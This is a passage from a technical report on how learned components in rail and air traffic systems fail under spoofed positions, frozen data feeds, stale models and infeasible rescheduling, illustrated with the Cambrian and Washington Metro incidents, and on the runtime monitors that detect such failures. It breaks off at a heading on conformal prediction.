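Spoofing can also corrupt an aircraft's clock. Over oceans, where there is no radar, aircraft send position reports by data link with a time stamp from that clock. CANSO warns that the ground system may discard reports with the wrong time. If it does, the aircraft no longer qualifies for the reduced separation that depends on these reports, and nearby aircraft may have to give up their best altitudes to make room. A planning tool that still assumed the smaller separation would propose levels and routes that controllers could not use.

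### How false positions affect a conflict detector

Suppose two aircraft at the same level are on course to pass 2 miles apart, and spoofing shifts one aircraft's reported path 6 miles further from the other. The detector calculates a distance of 8 miles and gives no warning. A learned detector would probably give this pair a low score with high confidence, because pairs with such positions and speeds passed safely in its training data.

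Spoofing can also create false conflicts. A counterfeit signal from a single transmitter leads every receiver that accepts it to calculate nearly the same position. Several aircraft that are far apart may then appear to meet at one point, and the detector reports conflicts between all of them. Five aircraft at the same reported level would produce ten false conflicts at once, one for each pair.

Radar can be used to check ADS-B positions because it doesn't rely on the aircraft's satellite receiver. For oceanic flights that lose their data link, CANSO advises controllers to use every surveillance system available, including primary radar, which detects an aircraft from reflected radio waves alone. But primary radar does not reach the middle of an ocean, and a detector that receives only ADS-B data has no other source to check it against.

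So far, this risk is inferred from how the systems work. The interference figures count affected flights but don't measure how often a learned detector missed a conflict as a result. The risk would grow if a provider introduced a detector trained only on clean data in an area with regular spoofing.

### What happens when a rail feed freezes

A train delay predictor has to decide what to assume when it receives no new report from a train. *RIDE* includes a rule for this in its definition of the last known delay. If d is the delay at the train's last reported event, s the scheduled time of its next event and t the time of the snapshot, then

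last known delay = d + max(0, t − s − d)

The adjusted delay is the larger of d, the train's delay at its last recorded event, and t − s, the time since its next event was due. If a train was on time at its last event and was due at the next one at 10:00, but has not reported by 10:07, it must be at least seven minutes late. Without the adjustment, if that train had broken down, the translation baseline would show it as punctual for as long as it stood still.

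The formula wrongly treats missing reports as proof that a train is late. Suppose the feed freezes at 09:59 and the train passes on time at 10:00. No report arrives, so at 10:07 the formula gives a false delay of 7 minutes. The false delay grows by a minute for every minute the feed remains frozen.

A freeze of the whole feed would affect nearly every train. RIDE's 15 future events extend about 40 minutes ahead, so a train passes an event roughly every 2.7 minutes. After a seven-minute freeze, most punctual trains would therefore appear between four and seven minutes late. An alert dispatcher would probably realise that 200 trains had not all been delayed at once.

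A partial freeze is more misleading than a full one. If reports stop from only one line, every train on it appears not to have reached its next station, just as if the line were blocked. The model has no other information to tell the two cases apart. The adjusted delays are entirely false if only the feed has frozen, although for a real blockage they are, if anything, too low.

The five learned models in RIDE would carry the error into their forecasts, because they add their predicted change to the last known delay. If a model predicts that the train in the example will regain one minute, it forecasts a six-minute delay for a train that is on time. The model could correct this only by predicting a sudden recovery of seven minutes. Its other inputs would make that prediction less likely, because they include average delays on the track ahead, which the same frozen feed would also have inflated.

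RIDE's error figures do not show how the models would perform in these cases. Its developers built the snapshots from historical records, which presumably include reports that reached the control centre late. A snapshot for 10:07 can then contain an event from 10:06 that a live system would not have received until 10:08. Developers could test the effect by removing the last few minutes of reports from some snapshots and measuring how much the forecasts worsened.

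### How a false delay becomes a real one

Suppose train A is due at a junction at 10:00 and train B at 10:03, with a minimum headway of three minutes. Both are on time, but a faulty input shows A as six minutes late. The dispatcher sees that A is expected at 10:06 and lets B go first at 10:03. Train A arrives at 10:00 but is held at a red signal until 10:06, so the dispatcher's decision causes the six-minute delay that the faulty input showed.

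The mistake is hard to find afterwards. The tool predicted a six-minute delay and the train was six minutes late, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would show no error. If the developers later retrain the model on data from that day, the false report will count as a reliable input. To find the mistake, they would have to compare the reported delay with an independent record of when A arrived at the signal.

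The new delay can then spread to other trains. If a train runs late, the next train on the same track is late by

max(0, delay of the train ahead − buffer)

where the buffer is the planned interval between the two trains minus the minimum headway. For trains planned every five minutes with a three-minute headway, the buffer is two minutes. A delay of six minutes then becomes four minutes for the second train, two for the third and zero for the fourth, or 12 minutes in total. If the trains run every four minutes, the buffer is only one minute and the total rises to 21.

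If the first delay d is a multiple of a constant buffer b, the total delay is d(d + b)/(2b). Doubling the first delay from 6 to 12 minutes on the busier line raises the total from 21 to 78 minutes. An input error that is harmless on a quiet line can therefore cause long delays on a busy one. The formula assumes that trains keep their order and have no other spare time, so a good dispatcher can often achieve a lower total. Delays also spread when a late train has to form the next service in the other direction. The buffer is then the planned turnaround time minus the shortest possible one.

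### The Cambrian line's missing speed restrictions

Conventional software can also give people outdated information, as happened on the Cambrian lines in Wales in October 2017. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the case. These lines have no trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions on a separate system, called GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre.

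Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted automatically, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, so GEST had to send them again. This time GEST did not send them because the part of its program that did so had failed, probably as a result of a corrupted database. The same part also updated the signallers' display.

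The display therefore continued to show the data from before the restart, with green flags for restrictions in force. Before allowing trains to run again, the signallers followed their procedure of comparing the display with a printed list, and everything matched. The software should also have blocked the button for resuming service if the radio block centre's data was wrong, but the failure had left the button active. The green flags normally reappear one by one after a restart. This time they all came back together, which was the one visible clue, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for it.

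The next morning, three trains ran over the line without their drivers reporting a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see an approaching train. A train first visible from 100 metres away, for example, would reach the crossing in 12 seconds at 30 km/h but in only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault.

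The display had been out of date for about 11 hours. RAIB found that the designers had relied on the signallers' check to achieve the required level of safety, but a single failure could disable both the upload and the display the signallers were checking, making this a common-cause failure. A French high-speed line that was to use similar equipment had avoided the problem by storing the restrictions in permanent memory, a change its developers had made for other reasons.

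No machine-learning component was involved, but a dispatching tool that took its speed restrictions from GEST would have received the same outdated information as the signallers. Its agreement with their display would have seemed to confirm that the information was correct.

### The Washington Metro collision

In the 2009 Washington Metrorail collision, the train control system's information was false but only a second old. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the automatic system lost track of a train. The system divides the line into sections called track circuits and sends an electrical signal through the rails of each one. A train's wheels divert the signal, so if the signal reaches the receiver, the system registers the section as empty.

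On 16 and 17 June, technicians replaced a component of one track circuit near Fort Totten station and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. At this setting, an oscillation in the equipment produced a false signal, which reached the receiver through the equipment rack and looked like the real one. For the next five days, the circuit registered as empty while almost every train passed over it.

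The system sent no speed commands to a train it could not detect, and the train's equipment treated the lack of commands as an order to stop. Earlier trains evidently had enough momentum to reach the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, train 214 was allowed 45 mph but entered the faulty section at about 25 because its driver was following another train in heavy traffic. It stopped with its whole length inside the section.

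Train 112, running automatically behind train 214, had received a command to stop. After 39 seconds, the command changed to 55 mph because the section ahead appeared empty. The driver had told passengers there was a train in front, so she probably assumed it had moved on. The curve of the track hid train 214 until it was too late to stop. She applied the emergency brake, but the collision killed her and eight other people.

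The track circuit data was recent enough, since the central computer requested it every second, and each value was plausible on its own. But the sequence was impossible, because a train had entered a section and disappeared without reaching the next one. The program that calculated speed commands ignored earlier positions, so it could not detect this.

The control centre's software did look for such patterns, but it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and cancelled each after a minute if nobody responded. When a train disappeared from all track circuits for 30 seconds, the software removed it from the display without an alarm. Its designers had added this rule to get rid of "ghost" trains, which faulty circuits created more than 1,000 times a week. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

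A learned component trained on such data might well repeat the mistake. Trains disappeared from the records every day and were almost always false detections, so a model would learn to treat a disappearing train as harmless. It would need correctly labelled examples of real trains that had disappeared to learn the difference. Investigators found that an earlier fault had led to two near-collisions at another station in 2005, but two examples are very few to learn from.

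### How models become stale

A model can also make wrong predictions from accurate, current data if the network has changed since the model was trained. Suppose trains need ten minutes between two stations, but the timetable allows only eight. The model learns that trains lose two minutes there. If planners then allow ten minutes, trains will stay on time, but the model may still forecast a two-minute delay. The translation baseline gives the right answer because it assumes that a train's current delay won't change.

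How well a model handles such a change depends on what it has learned. The models in RIDE receive the planned times as inputs, so one that has learned how long trains actually take could adjust its forecast, but one that has learned how much time trains usually lose at that point in their journey could not. A newly opened station is harder because the models have no past events there to learn from.

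RIDE indirectly tests how ageing affects its models. European railways introduce their annual timetables in mid-December, so the two years of training data included at most about two weeks of the 2025 timetable. The models still beat the baseline on 2025 data, which suggests that an ordinary annual timetable change does not eliminate their advantage. But RIDE does not compare them with models trained on 2025 data, so the loss due to ageing remains unknown.

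The graph neural network's average error was 23 seconds lower than the baseline's. If the baseline's error stayed the same, outdated patterns would have to shift the network's forecasts by at least 23 seconds on average before it became worse than the baseline. Shifting one forecast in five by two minutes could be enough.

Authorities publish changes to air routes and airspace on a 28-day cycle. These changes could cause errors in the static Madrid detector because its inputs include each aircraft's longitude and latitude. If two routes cross at a certain point, the model can learn that aircraft near there are more likely to come close to each other. When planners move the crossing 20 miles east, the model may keep giving high scores at the old point and low scores at the new one. A detector that calculates the distance between projected paths does not have this problem, but a learned trajectory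 model that supplies those paths may still predict turns at the old point.

Retraining takes time because there is little data from the new situation at first. The Belgian network produces about 2.6 million train events a month, so a delay predictor can soon learn how trains normally run under a new timetable. Examples of major disruptions may take much longer to collect. The shortage is worse for conflict detectors because close encounters are so rare. Developers can keep older examples of rare events, but these also contain the old routes and timetables whose influence retraining is supposed to remove.

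## How learned rescheduling produces infeasible or poor plans

Researchers have trained models to help railways produce new plans after a disruption. Marques, Moro and Ramos (2025), in *Data-driven insights to reduce uncertainty from disruptive events in passenger railways*, distinguish minor disturbances, which a railway can manage by changing train times, from disruptions, which also require changes to vehicle and crew schedules. Most learned rescheduling methods choose only routes, platforms, train order and times, and assume that enough vehicles and staff are available.

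### What makes a plan feasible

In *Learning-Enhanced Reduce—Repair—Refine—Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming*, a study from Dresden, Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues (2026) define the platforming problem for a German station with eight platform tracks. Each train needs an inbound route to a platform, an outbound route from the same platform, and a time for each movement. A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint. Trains must avoid closed tracks and switches, keep the minimum headway wherever their routes meet, and wait no longer than permitted outside the station or at the platform. The planner may cancel a train that starts at this station, but must find a route for one that arrives from elsewhere.

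Among the feasible plans, the best is the one with the lowest cost:

cost = λ₁ · cancellations + λ₂ · extra waiting + λ₃ · platform changes + λ₄ · route changes

The weights λ decrease from left to right, and the weight for a cancellation is by far the largest.

Trains at this station have an average of 12 to 15 possible routes in each direction. Ten trains with 12 inbound routes each have about 62 billion route combinations, not counting different orders or times. Haque and colleagues allow 180 seconds to find a plan.

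A learned component can reschedule trains directly or help an optimiser do it. A direct policy maps the current situation to decisions, such as holding a train or sending it left at a switch. It is fast, but a series of permitted moves can still leave trains unable to proceed. In the other approach, an optimiser searches combinations of decisions and checks them against the constraints, while the learned component narrows or guides the search. A wrong prediction can make the optimiser miss good plans or all feasible ones, but the optimiser will not return a plan that breaks its constraints. A plan that satisfies those constraints can still fail on the track if the optimiser received incorrect delays.

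### Direct policies in the Flatland competitions

The best public comparison of direct policies with search methods comes from competitions in Flatland, the rail simulator that AI4REALNET uses. According to AIcrowd, which hosted them, entrants in the first edition mainly used operations research, the mathematical methods behind conventional scheduling. Later editions encouraged reinforcement learning.

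Search methods outperformed reinforcement learning in the 2020 competition. *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) reports that the best search program brought 98.6 per cent of trains to their destinations and scored 297.5 points. The best reinforcement-learning entry brought in 78.5 per cent and scored 214.2, so about 15 times as many trains failed to arrive. The winning program planned trains one after another around the paths it had already assigned, then replanned groups of trains to improve the result.

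A typical failure in Flatland is deadlock, in which trains block each other permanently. Suppose a single-track line connects two stations with two tracks each. Two eastbound trains fill the western station, and two westbound trains fill the eastern one. No train can leave, because the station ahead of it is full. An interlocking would prevent a collision but could not resolve the deadlock, so a dispatcher would have to reverse a train. Trains arriving behind these four would get stuck too. *Flatland Competition 2020* describes this domino effect.

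Each of the four trains may have had a clear track when it set off. *Flatland-RL* (2020), which introduced the Flatland simulator, notes that local information alone is not enough to solve such coordination tasks.

Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* that learned policies also struggle because they get little practice at departure decisions, which determine how crowded the network becomes. A train departs only once but needs routing decisions throughout its journey, so fewer than 15 per cent of the forward moves in their analysis were departures. Holding a train back also looks like a loss for that train, even if it helps the others. Departures, like conflicts in air traffic data, are the most important cases but contribute least to training because they are rare.

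Castagna and colleagues trained one policy for departures and another for routing. Both learned to imitate a search program's choices. The developers removed from the training data any trains that never arrived, so the remaining examples probably included few of the choices that lead to deadlock.

With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, and on average no more than four were in deadlock. Most of the other 36 or so never departed, because the departure policy held them until they no longer had time to finish. The low deadlock rate is only partly a success, because trains that never depart cannot end up in deadlock.

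The two policies still delivered the most trains of all the methods tested at this density, nearly twice as many as the alternatives. But Castagna and colleagues ran every train at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with a peak of 46 under the competition's mixed speeds. They reran the older methods under these conditions, which those methods weren't designed for. They note that the 2020 winner also replanned parts of its solution, but they describe the version they tested only as planning trains one after another, so the comparison may have left out the replanning. The study is good evidence for separating the two decisions, but it only weakly supports the claim that learned policies now outperform the best search methods.

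It also shows little about how the policies would cope with larger networks or unfamiliar breakdowns. The developers stopped training the routing policy once it could get more than half of 15 trains to their destinations on a 30-by-30-cell map. The 80-train test used a 35-by-30 map, so it mainly tested denser traffic. *Flatland Competition 2020* had already warned that training on small maps might not scale. Breakdowns lasted 20 to 50 time steps at every level, and their probability fell from 1 in 540 with 7 trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80. If these are rates per train and time step, the whole network averaged one breakdown every 77 to 90 steps at every level.

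CORDIS gives no scores for AI4REALNET's railway agents, so this study, which the project funded, is the best available evidence of their performance. A new competition, which Egli (2026) announced in *Flatland-rl* in May, may provide a fairer comparison. Entrants can use reinforcement learning or operations research to handle dense traffic with unforeseen events.

### How the Dresden method shrinks the problem

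Haque and colleagues use learning to narrow an optimiser's search. Most disruptions affect only part of a station, so many trains can keep their planned routes. If a model can identify those routes in advance, the optimiser only has to search the rest.

The developers simulated 2,412 switch failures and platform closures and gave the full optimiser up to an hour to solve each one. They then trained a separate classifier for each of the timetable's 72 routes to predict whether every train planned on that route will stay on it, based on information such as the disruption's location, start time and number of affected trains. They used 1,586 disruptions for training, 600 to choose between models, and 226 for the final test.

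When a new disruption occurs, the method works in four stages:

1. **Reduce:** It fixes the trains on every route that the classifiers predict will stay in use. In the test, this typically settled more than half of the routing choices.
2. **Repair:** If no feasible plan remains, it releases as few of these fixings as possible.
3. **Refine:** Once it has a plan, it releases the trains that the plan cancels or delays, along with trains that interact with them.
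4. **Optimise:** It searches the enlarged problem for a better plan, and repeats the refinement if time allows.

If a classifier wrongly predicts that a route will stay in use, holding that route fixed may exclude the best plan or every feasible plan. The opposite error, predicting a change that isn't needed, only gives the optimiser more work to do.

Suppose platform 1 closes at 10:00 and train A is due there at 10:05. A can wait outside the station for at most five minutes, and the only other platforms it can use are 2 and 3. Trains B and C are due to occupy those platforms from 10:03 to 10:20. The best plan moves B to platform 4 and gives platform 2 to A. If the model fixes B to its planned route, A has no platform available by 10:10, so the reduced problem has no feasible plan.

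The first reduction was infeasible in 77 of the 226 test disruptions (34 per cent) and in 50 of the 128 hard ones (39 per cent). A disruption counted as hard if the full optimiser needed more than six minutes to find a plan provably within 4 per cent of the best.

### Why classifier accuracy is a poor guide

The table groups the test disruptions by the number of fixings that wrongly kept a train on its planned route. Among disruptions with at least one such error, those with more errors were no more likely to produce an infeasible problem.

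| Wrong fixings | Disruptions | First reduction infeasible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 57% |
| 2–3 | 53 | 20 | 38% |
| 4–6 | 48 | 17 | 35% |
| 7 or more | 48 | 13 | 27% |

The harm depends on which train the model wrongly fixes. In the example above, suppose the best plan also moves trains D, E and F to save each a minute. Wrongly fixing all three loses those three minutes, while wrongly fixing B alone leaves no feasible plan. In the Dresden test, three of the 72 routes accounted for 80.4 per cent of the fixings that the repair stage released, and 56 accounted for none.

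This does not explain why the share falls as errors increase. Part of the reason may be how the study defines an error. It takes each label from a single reference plan, but another equally good plan might have kept a route that the reference plan changed, so disruptions with many apparent errors may be those with many good alternatives.

A set of classifiers can therefore have higher average accuracy than another and still cause more infeasible problems. Over 100 disruptions, a set of 72 classifiers makes 7,200 predictions. If one set makes 200 errors, all on routes like those of D, E and F, it is 97.2 per cent accurate and causes no infeasible problems. If another set makes only 40 errors, but each fixes a critical train in a different disruption, it is 99.4 per cent accurate and causes 40 infeasible problems.

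Choosing the best type of model for each route improved the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.005 over using random forests throughout. That gain could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which routes it affects. A better test would count infeasible problems and measure how much fixing routes in advance worsens the final plan. Developers could also leave the few critical routes unfixed, but the optimiser would then have more options to search.

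### Repair, refinement and the final plans

The repair stage looks for a feasible plan that changes as few fixings as possible. Let ûᵢ be 1 if the model fixes a train to route i and 0 if it excludes that route, and let uᵢ be the value in the repaired plan. The optimiser then minimises

Σ |uᵢ − ûᵢ|

without relaxing any of the station's own constraints. On average it released 2.86 fixings. An alternative that resolved one conflict at a time released 20.34, because it could not take back early releases that later proved unnecessary.

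Repair makes a plan feasible but not necessarily good. In the infeasible cases, just over half of the wrong fixings stayed in place because the plan could become feasible without releasing them. Even when the first reduction was feasible, it often excluded much better plans. Among the 78 hard disruptions of this kind, refinement improved the final plan in 59, with a median reduction of 39 per cent in weighted cost. It made the plan worse in ten, probably because the larger search used up time. Changes in weighted cost do not translate directly into minutes of delay.

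With 180 seconds each, the complete method usually did at least as well as the full optimiser:

| Result against the full optimiser | All 226 disruptions | 128 hard disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Better plan | 56.7% | 77.4% |
| Worse plan | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Worse by more than 20% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

The learned method's advantage comes mostly from the hard cases. Judging from the percentages, it found a better plan in only about 30 per cent of the other 98 cases. Its plan was worse in roughly one case in six, and a dispatcher could not tell from that plan alone that a better one existed. A control centre with enough computing power could run both methods at once and use the better plan.

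The full optimiser produces better plans when it has an hour, though that is too long for a dispatcher to wait. The learned method's three-minute plans matched these in 28.1 per cent of the hard cases and came within 5 per cent in another 19.5 per cent.

Haque and colleagues also compared their method with a greedy heuristic, which plans trains one by one and keeps its earlier decisions. The heuristic found its first plan in 0.7 seconds on average but found none in 10 of the 226 cases. The learned method took a median of 4.6 seconds and always found a feasible plan within a minute. This reliability comes from a fallback rather than from the classifiers. If repair fails, the method discards all the fixings and gives the full problem to the optimiser.

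The test disruptions were new combinations of place, time and duration, but all came from one station and one timetable. A new timetable might use some of the 53 routes that had no classifier. The optimiser also assumes that the length of the closure is known, but in the first minutes of a real disruption that length is usually a guess.

### Learning only the order of the search

*Graph Learning-Assisted Logic-Based Benders Decomposition for Distributionally Robust In-Station Train Rescheduling* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026) addresses the uncertain length of closures and gives the learned component a smaller role. In its method, one program chooses the routes and another works out the best order and times for them. The result goes back to the first program as a new constraint, called a cut. The cut excludes the combination of routes if no timing works, and otherwise records the least delay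 that the combination can cause.

The method also solves simplified problems in which trains compete for only one piece of track. Ignoring the other conflicts cannot increase the delay, so each answer is a lower bound on the delay in every plan in which the same trains use that track. The model station has 45 such pieces, and the program checks only two in each round, with a limit of five seconds per replanning. A graph neural network predicts which pieces will raise the lower bound most for the time spent.

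A bad prediction wastes time, but it cannot exclude a feasible plan or make a bound false. At any moment,

lower bound ≤ delay of the best possible plan ≤ delay of the best plan found

If the lower bound is 80 train-minutes and the best plan found causes 100, no other plan can save more than 20. This is a stronger guarantee than the Dresden method gives while its fixings are in place, but it does not ensure a good plan within five seconds. Li and colleagues do not report the gap between the bound and the best plan when time ran out.

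On 28 test cases with up to 50 trains, the method's schedules had an average total delay of 61.1 train-minutes, compared with 73.3 for tabu search and 76.5 for variable neighbourhood search, two established search methods. In a separate test on four cases, adding the learned ordering cut the average delay from 85.2 to 60.9 train-minutes. It is unclear how much of this improvement was due to the network, because when the method allows for errors in its probabilities, as it did in the main tests, it ranks pieces of track by a calculated risk and often uses the network's scores only to break ties.

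Another result suggests that plan quality varied considerably. When Li and colleagues halved the trains' late arrivals and extra processing times, the average delay rose from 60.9 to 82.6 train-minutes. A perfect planner facing the same closures would not do worse with smaller delays, because it could hold trains back and follow the plan it would have used for the larger ones.

The guarantee applies only to the situation described in the model. The method considers six possible reopening times, each with a probability of one in six. To allow for errors in these probabilities, it can shift up to 10 percentage points between them, so the probability of the worst time could rise from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the lowest average delay under the least favourable probabilities. The shift cannot add a reopening time that the forecast left out.

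Li and colleagues tested this by making closures shorter or longer than predicted. The table compares the delay, in train-minutes, under the cautious plan and under one that used the forecast probabilities unchanged.

| Scale of actual closures | Forecast probabilities | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Half the predicted scale | 97.6 | 100.9 |
| As predicted | 132.1 | 128.0 |
| Twice the predicted scale | 255.4 | 284.4 |

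The cautious plan was 3 per cent better when the predicted scale was right but 11 per cent worse when closures were twice as long. These figures also come from only four cases, so the difference might not hold in a larger test. But they show that a method can satisfy its mathematical guarantee and still produce a poor plan from a bad forecast.

Better information about the closure helped more. In a test on six cases, reports on the progress of repairs cut the average delay by 21.7 per cent compared with knowing only that the track was still closed, even though the reports arrived up to a minute late and gave the wrong stage 20 per cent of the time. Nearly all the benefit came from the three cases with the most trains. In one of them, the program used the updated forecast to move a train to another track, and the train entered the station about 9 minutes into the closure. Without the reports,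 the program kept the train waiting for its original track, and it entered after almost 35 minutes.

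## How a system can tell that its learned component is unreliable

A fallback is the rule, stored plan or person that takes over from a learned component. It helps only if something triggers it in time, and the component rarely signals that anything is wrong. A delay predictor with a frozen feed still returns a number of minutes, and a conflict detector with a spoofed position still returns a score between 0 and 1. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which run beside the component and decide whether the system may use its output.

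A monitor must detect a failure early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose two aircraft will lose separation in six minutes, the controller needs two minutes to find a solution, and the aircraft need one minute to turn. The monitor then has three minutes to flag a failure in the conflict detector. A monitor that waits for five bad checks at one-minute intervals would be too slow, no matter how accurate it is.

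| Monitor | Input | Triggers when | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-age limit | Time stamps | Data is too old | Late or missing data | Old data with a new time stamp |
| Cross-check | Two independent sensors | Readings differ too much | Spoofing, frozen tracks | Faults that affect both sensors |
| Output rules | The prediction or plan | The output breaks a rule | Impossible results | Possible but wrong results |
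| Baseline comparison | A learned and a simple forecast | The forecasts differ too much | Wild errors by the model | Errors common to both |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | The model's inputs | Inputs are unlike the training data | New conditions | Failures on ordinary-looking inputs |
| Prediction interval | The forecast and past errors | The interval is too wide for the decision | Forecasts with a known large uncertainty | Rare cases and changed conditions |

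### Limits on data age

Engineers can work out an age limit from the largest error they are willing to accept. For an aircraft that starts a turn at 25 degrees of bank just after its last update, the earlier error formula and a tolerance of 0.5 nautical miles (926 metres) give a limit of

t = √(2 · 926 / (9.81 · tan 25°)) ≈ 20 seconds

If a radar that rotates once every 12 seconds misses an aircraft once, its data on that aircraft can be up to 24 seconds old, so many single misses would trip this limit. A 30-second limit avoids that but allows an error of 1.1 miles.

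Timing the reports from a whole line is a better way to detect a frozen feed than setting a fixed time limit for each train, which works badly because a train on a long section may have nothing to report. If six trains each pass a reporting point every 2.7 minutes, a report arrives every 27 seconds on average. With random arrivals, the wait for the next report exceeds two minutes about 1.2 per cent of the time and five minutes about once in 67,000 waits. Five minutes without a report therefore suggests a frozen feed. A blocked line would rarely cause such a gap, since trains beyond the blockage keep moving.

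A limit on the age of data cannot detect a frozen value with a new time stamp, so the monitor also has to compare an aircraft's movement with its reported speed.

### Cross-checks between sensors

For aircraft, a monitor can compare ADS-B positions with radar positions, but it must first project both to the same moment. Suppose radar errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 miles and ADS-B errors 0.05 miles. The difference between the two positions then has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.05²), or about 0.21 miles, so it would seldom exceed 0.8 miles by chance. An alarm limit of 0.8 miles would detect a 6-mile spoofing shift immediately, but it would miss a gradual shift until the shift reached 0.8 miles.

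A system that compares two sources can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which source is wrong, so a third is useful. The sources must also be independent, unlike the signallers' display and the upload of speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines.

### Rules that outputs must obey

Some wrong outputs are physically impossible, and a simple rule can catch them. Suppose trains A and B run in the same direction on a single track with no passing place and a three-minute headway. A leaves at 10:00 and B at 10:05. If a model forecasts that A will arrive at 10:20 and B at 10:17, at least one forecast is wrong, because B cannot arrive until three minutes after A.

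Learned models may not follow such rules. *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (Elliker, Read and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to simulate Belgian trains in 30-second steps. At each step, a train stays where it is or advances one or two stations. The developers considered it impractical to specify the track-occupation rules precisely, so they left the model to learn them from past movements. Nothing in that design prevents a simulated train from passing another on single track.

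Similar rules for aircraft could reject impossible climb rates or sudden jumps in a predicted distance, such as the 8-mile jumps in one of the Madrid detectors. But rules of this kind don't catch a forecast that is plausible and wrong, such as a normal 10:15 arrival for train A when it has broken down.

### Disagreement with a simple baseline

A monitor can also compare the learned forecast with the translation baseline, which assumes that a train will keep its current delay. If a software fault turns 180 seconds into 180 minutes, the difference is obvious.

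The comparison works worst at the start of a disruption. Even the best models in *RIDE* predicted only a fraction of large increases in delay, so the two forecasts would usually differ by less than a ten-minute limit, even though both were far too low. If a model correctly forecast 21 extra minutes, the monitor would reject that forecast. A large disagreement is therefore a better reason to alert the dispatcher than to switch to the baseline automatically.

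Comparing forecasts' past errors is a good way to find a stale model. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) found that tree-based models with many kinds of input predicted well within a month but significantly worse in future months. Models that used only the network's structure lost less accuracy. These were monthly predictions, so dispatching tools may lose a different amount. A railway can measure the loss on its own trains, because it can see from arrivals within an hour or so which forecast was closer. A conflict detector gets much less feedback, because controllers resolve most conflicts before anyone can see the outcome.

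### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. The simplest method sets a normal range for each input, but this misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how inputs vary together. For two inputs, it is

d = √((z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²))

where z₁ and z₂ are the inputs' distances from their averages in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose altitude and ground speed have a correlation of 0.8. An aircraft two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. One that is equally far above average in speed but two below in altitude has a distance of 6.3, although separate range checks would treat the two aircraft alike.

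Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and criticised studies that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". In their example, a black ceiling is unfamiliar to a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, but irrelevant to avoiding collisions. A new train number could trigger a false alarm in the same way.

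A missed warning is more dangerous than a false alarm. In the first minutes of a breakdown, a train's recorded delays look ordinary, and a spoofed aircraft can report a normal position and speed. An unfamiliar-input detector has little to detect in either case. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors are much worse at recognising inputs close to the training data than very different ones.

Some direct evidence suggests that the unfamiliarity of data is a poor measure of how much it harms a model. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain classification tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected changes in the data for all eight tasks, but the models' uncertainty estimates remained accurate in some and failed badly in others. The test results were almost uncorrelated with the severity of the failure.

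A monitor is also useless if it takes longer than the decision allows. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers gave running times, and even fewer considered the worst case. They recommend setting measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate. Too many missed failures make a monitor unsafe, and too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it.

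### A test of three monitors on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits the system was designed for. Another compared four properties of each image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections.

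The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
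| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected nearly half of the network's errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would not be available often enough for safety-critical use. The monitors removed 9.7 percentage points of error, but rejecting the same 40.8 per cent of images at random would have removed 8.2. Monitoring only the network's internal values gave nearly the same error rate among accepted outputs while rejecting about a fifth as many correct ones.

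The image check was more useful when the researchers added noise to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong 81.6 per cent of the time, and the check rejected every image. With the mildest noise, the check still rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on about two thirds of them. The monitor of internal values caught few errors in the noisy images, probably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on.

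The percentages apply to one small image model, but the scoring method also works for trains and air traffic. Developers of a delay predictor could count the bad forecasts they reject, the bad ones they accept and the good ones they wrongly reject, then compare the result with random rejection. They could also check, in the same order, whether the timetable is one the model was built for, whether the inputs look normal, and whether the model's internal values look normal. Rail and air traffic have an advantage over runway images because their outputs are times and positions, so engineers can write explicit rules for them.

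### Conformal prediction

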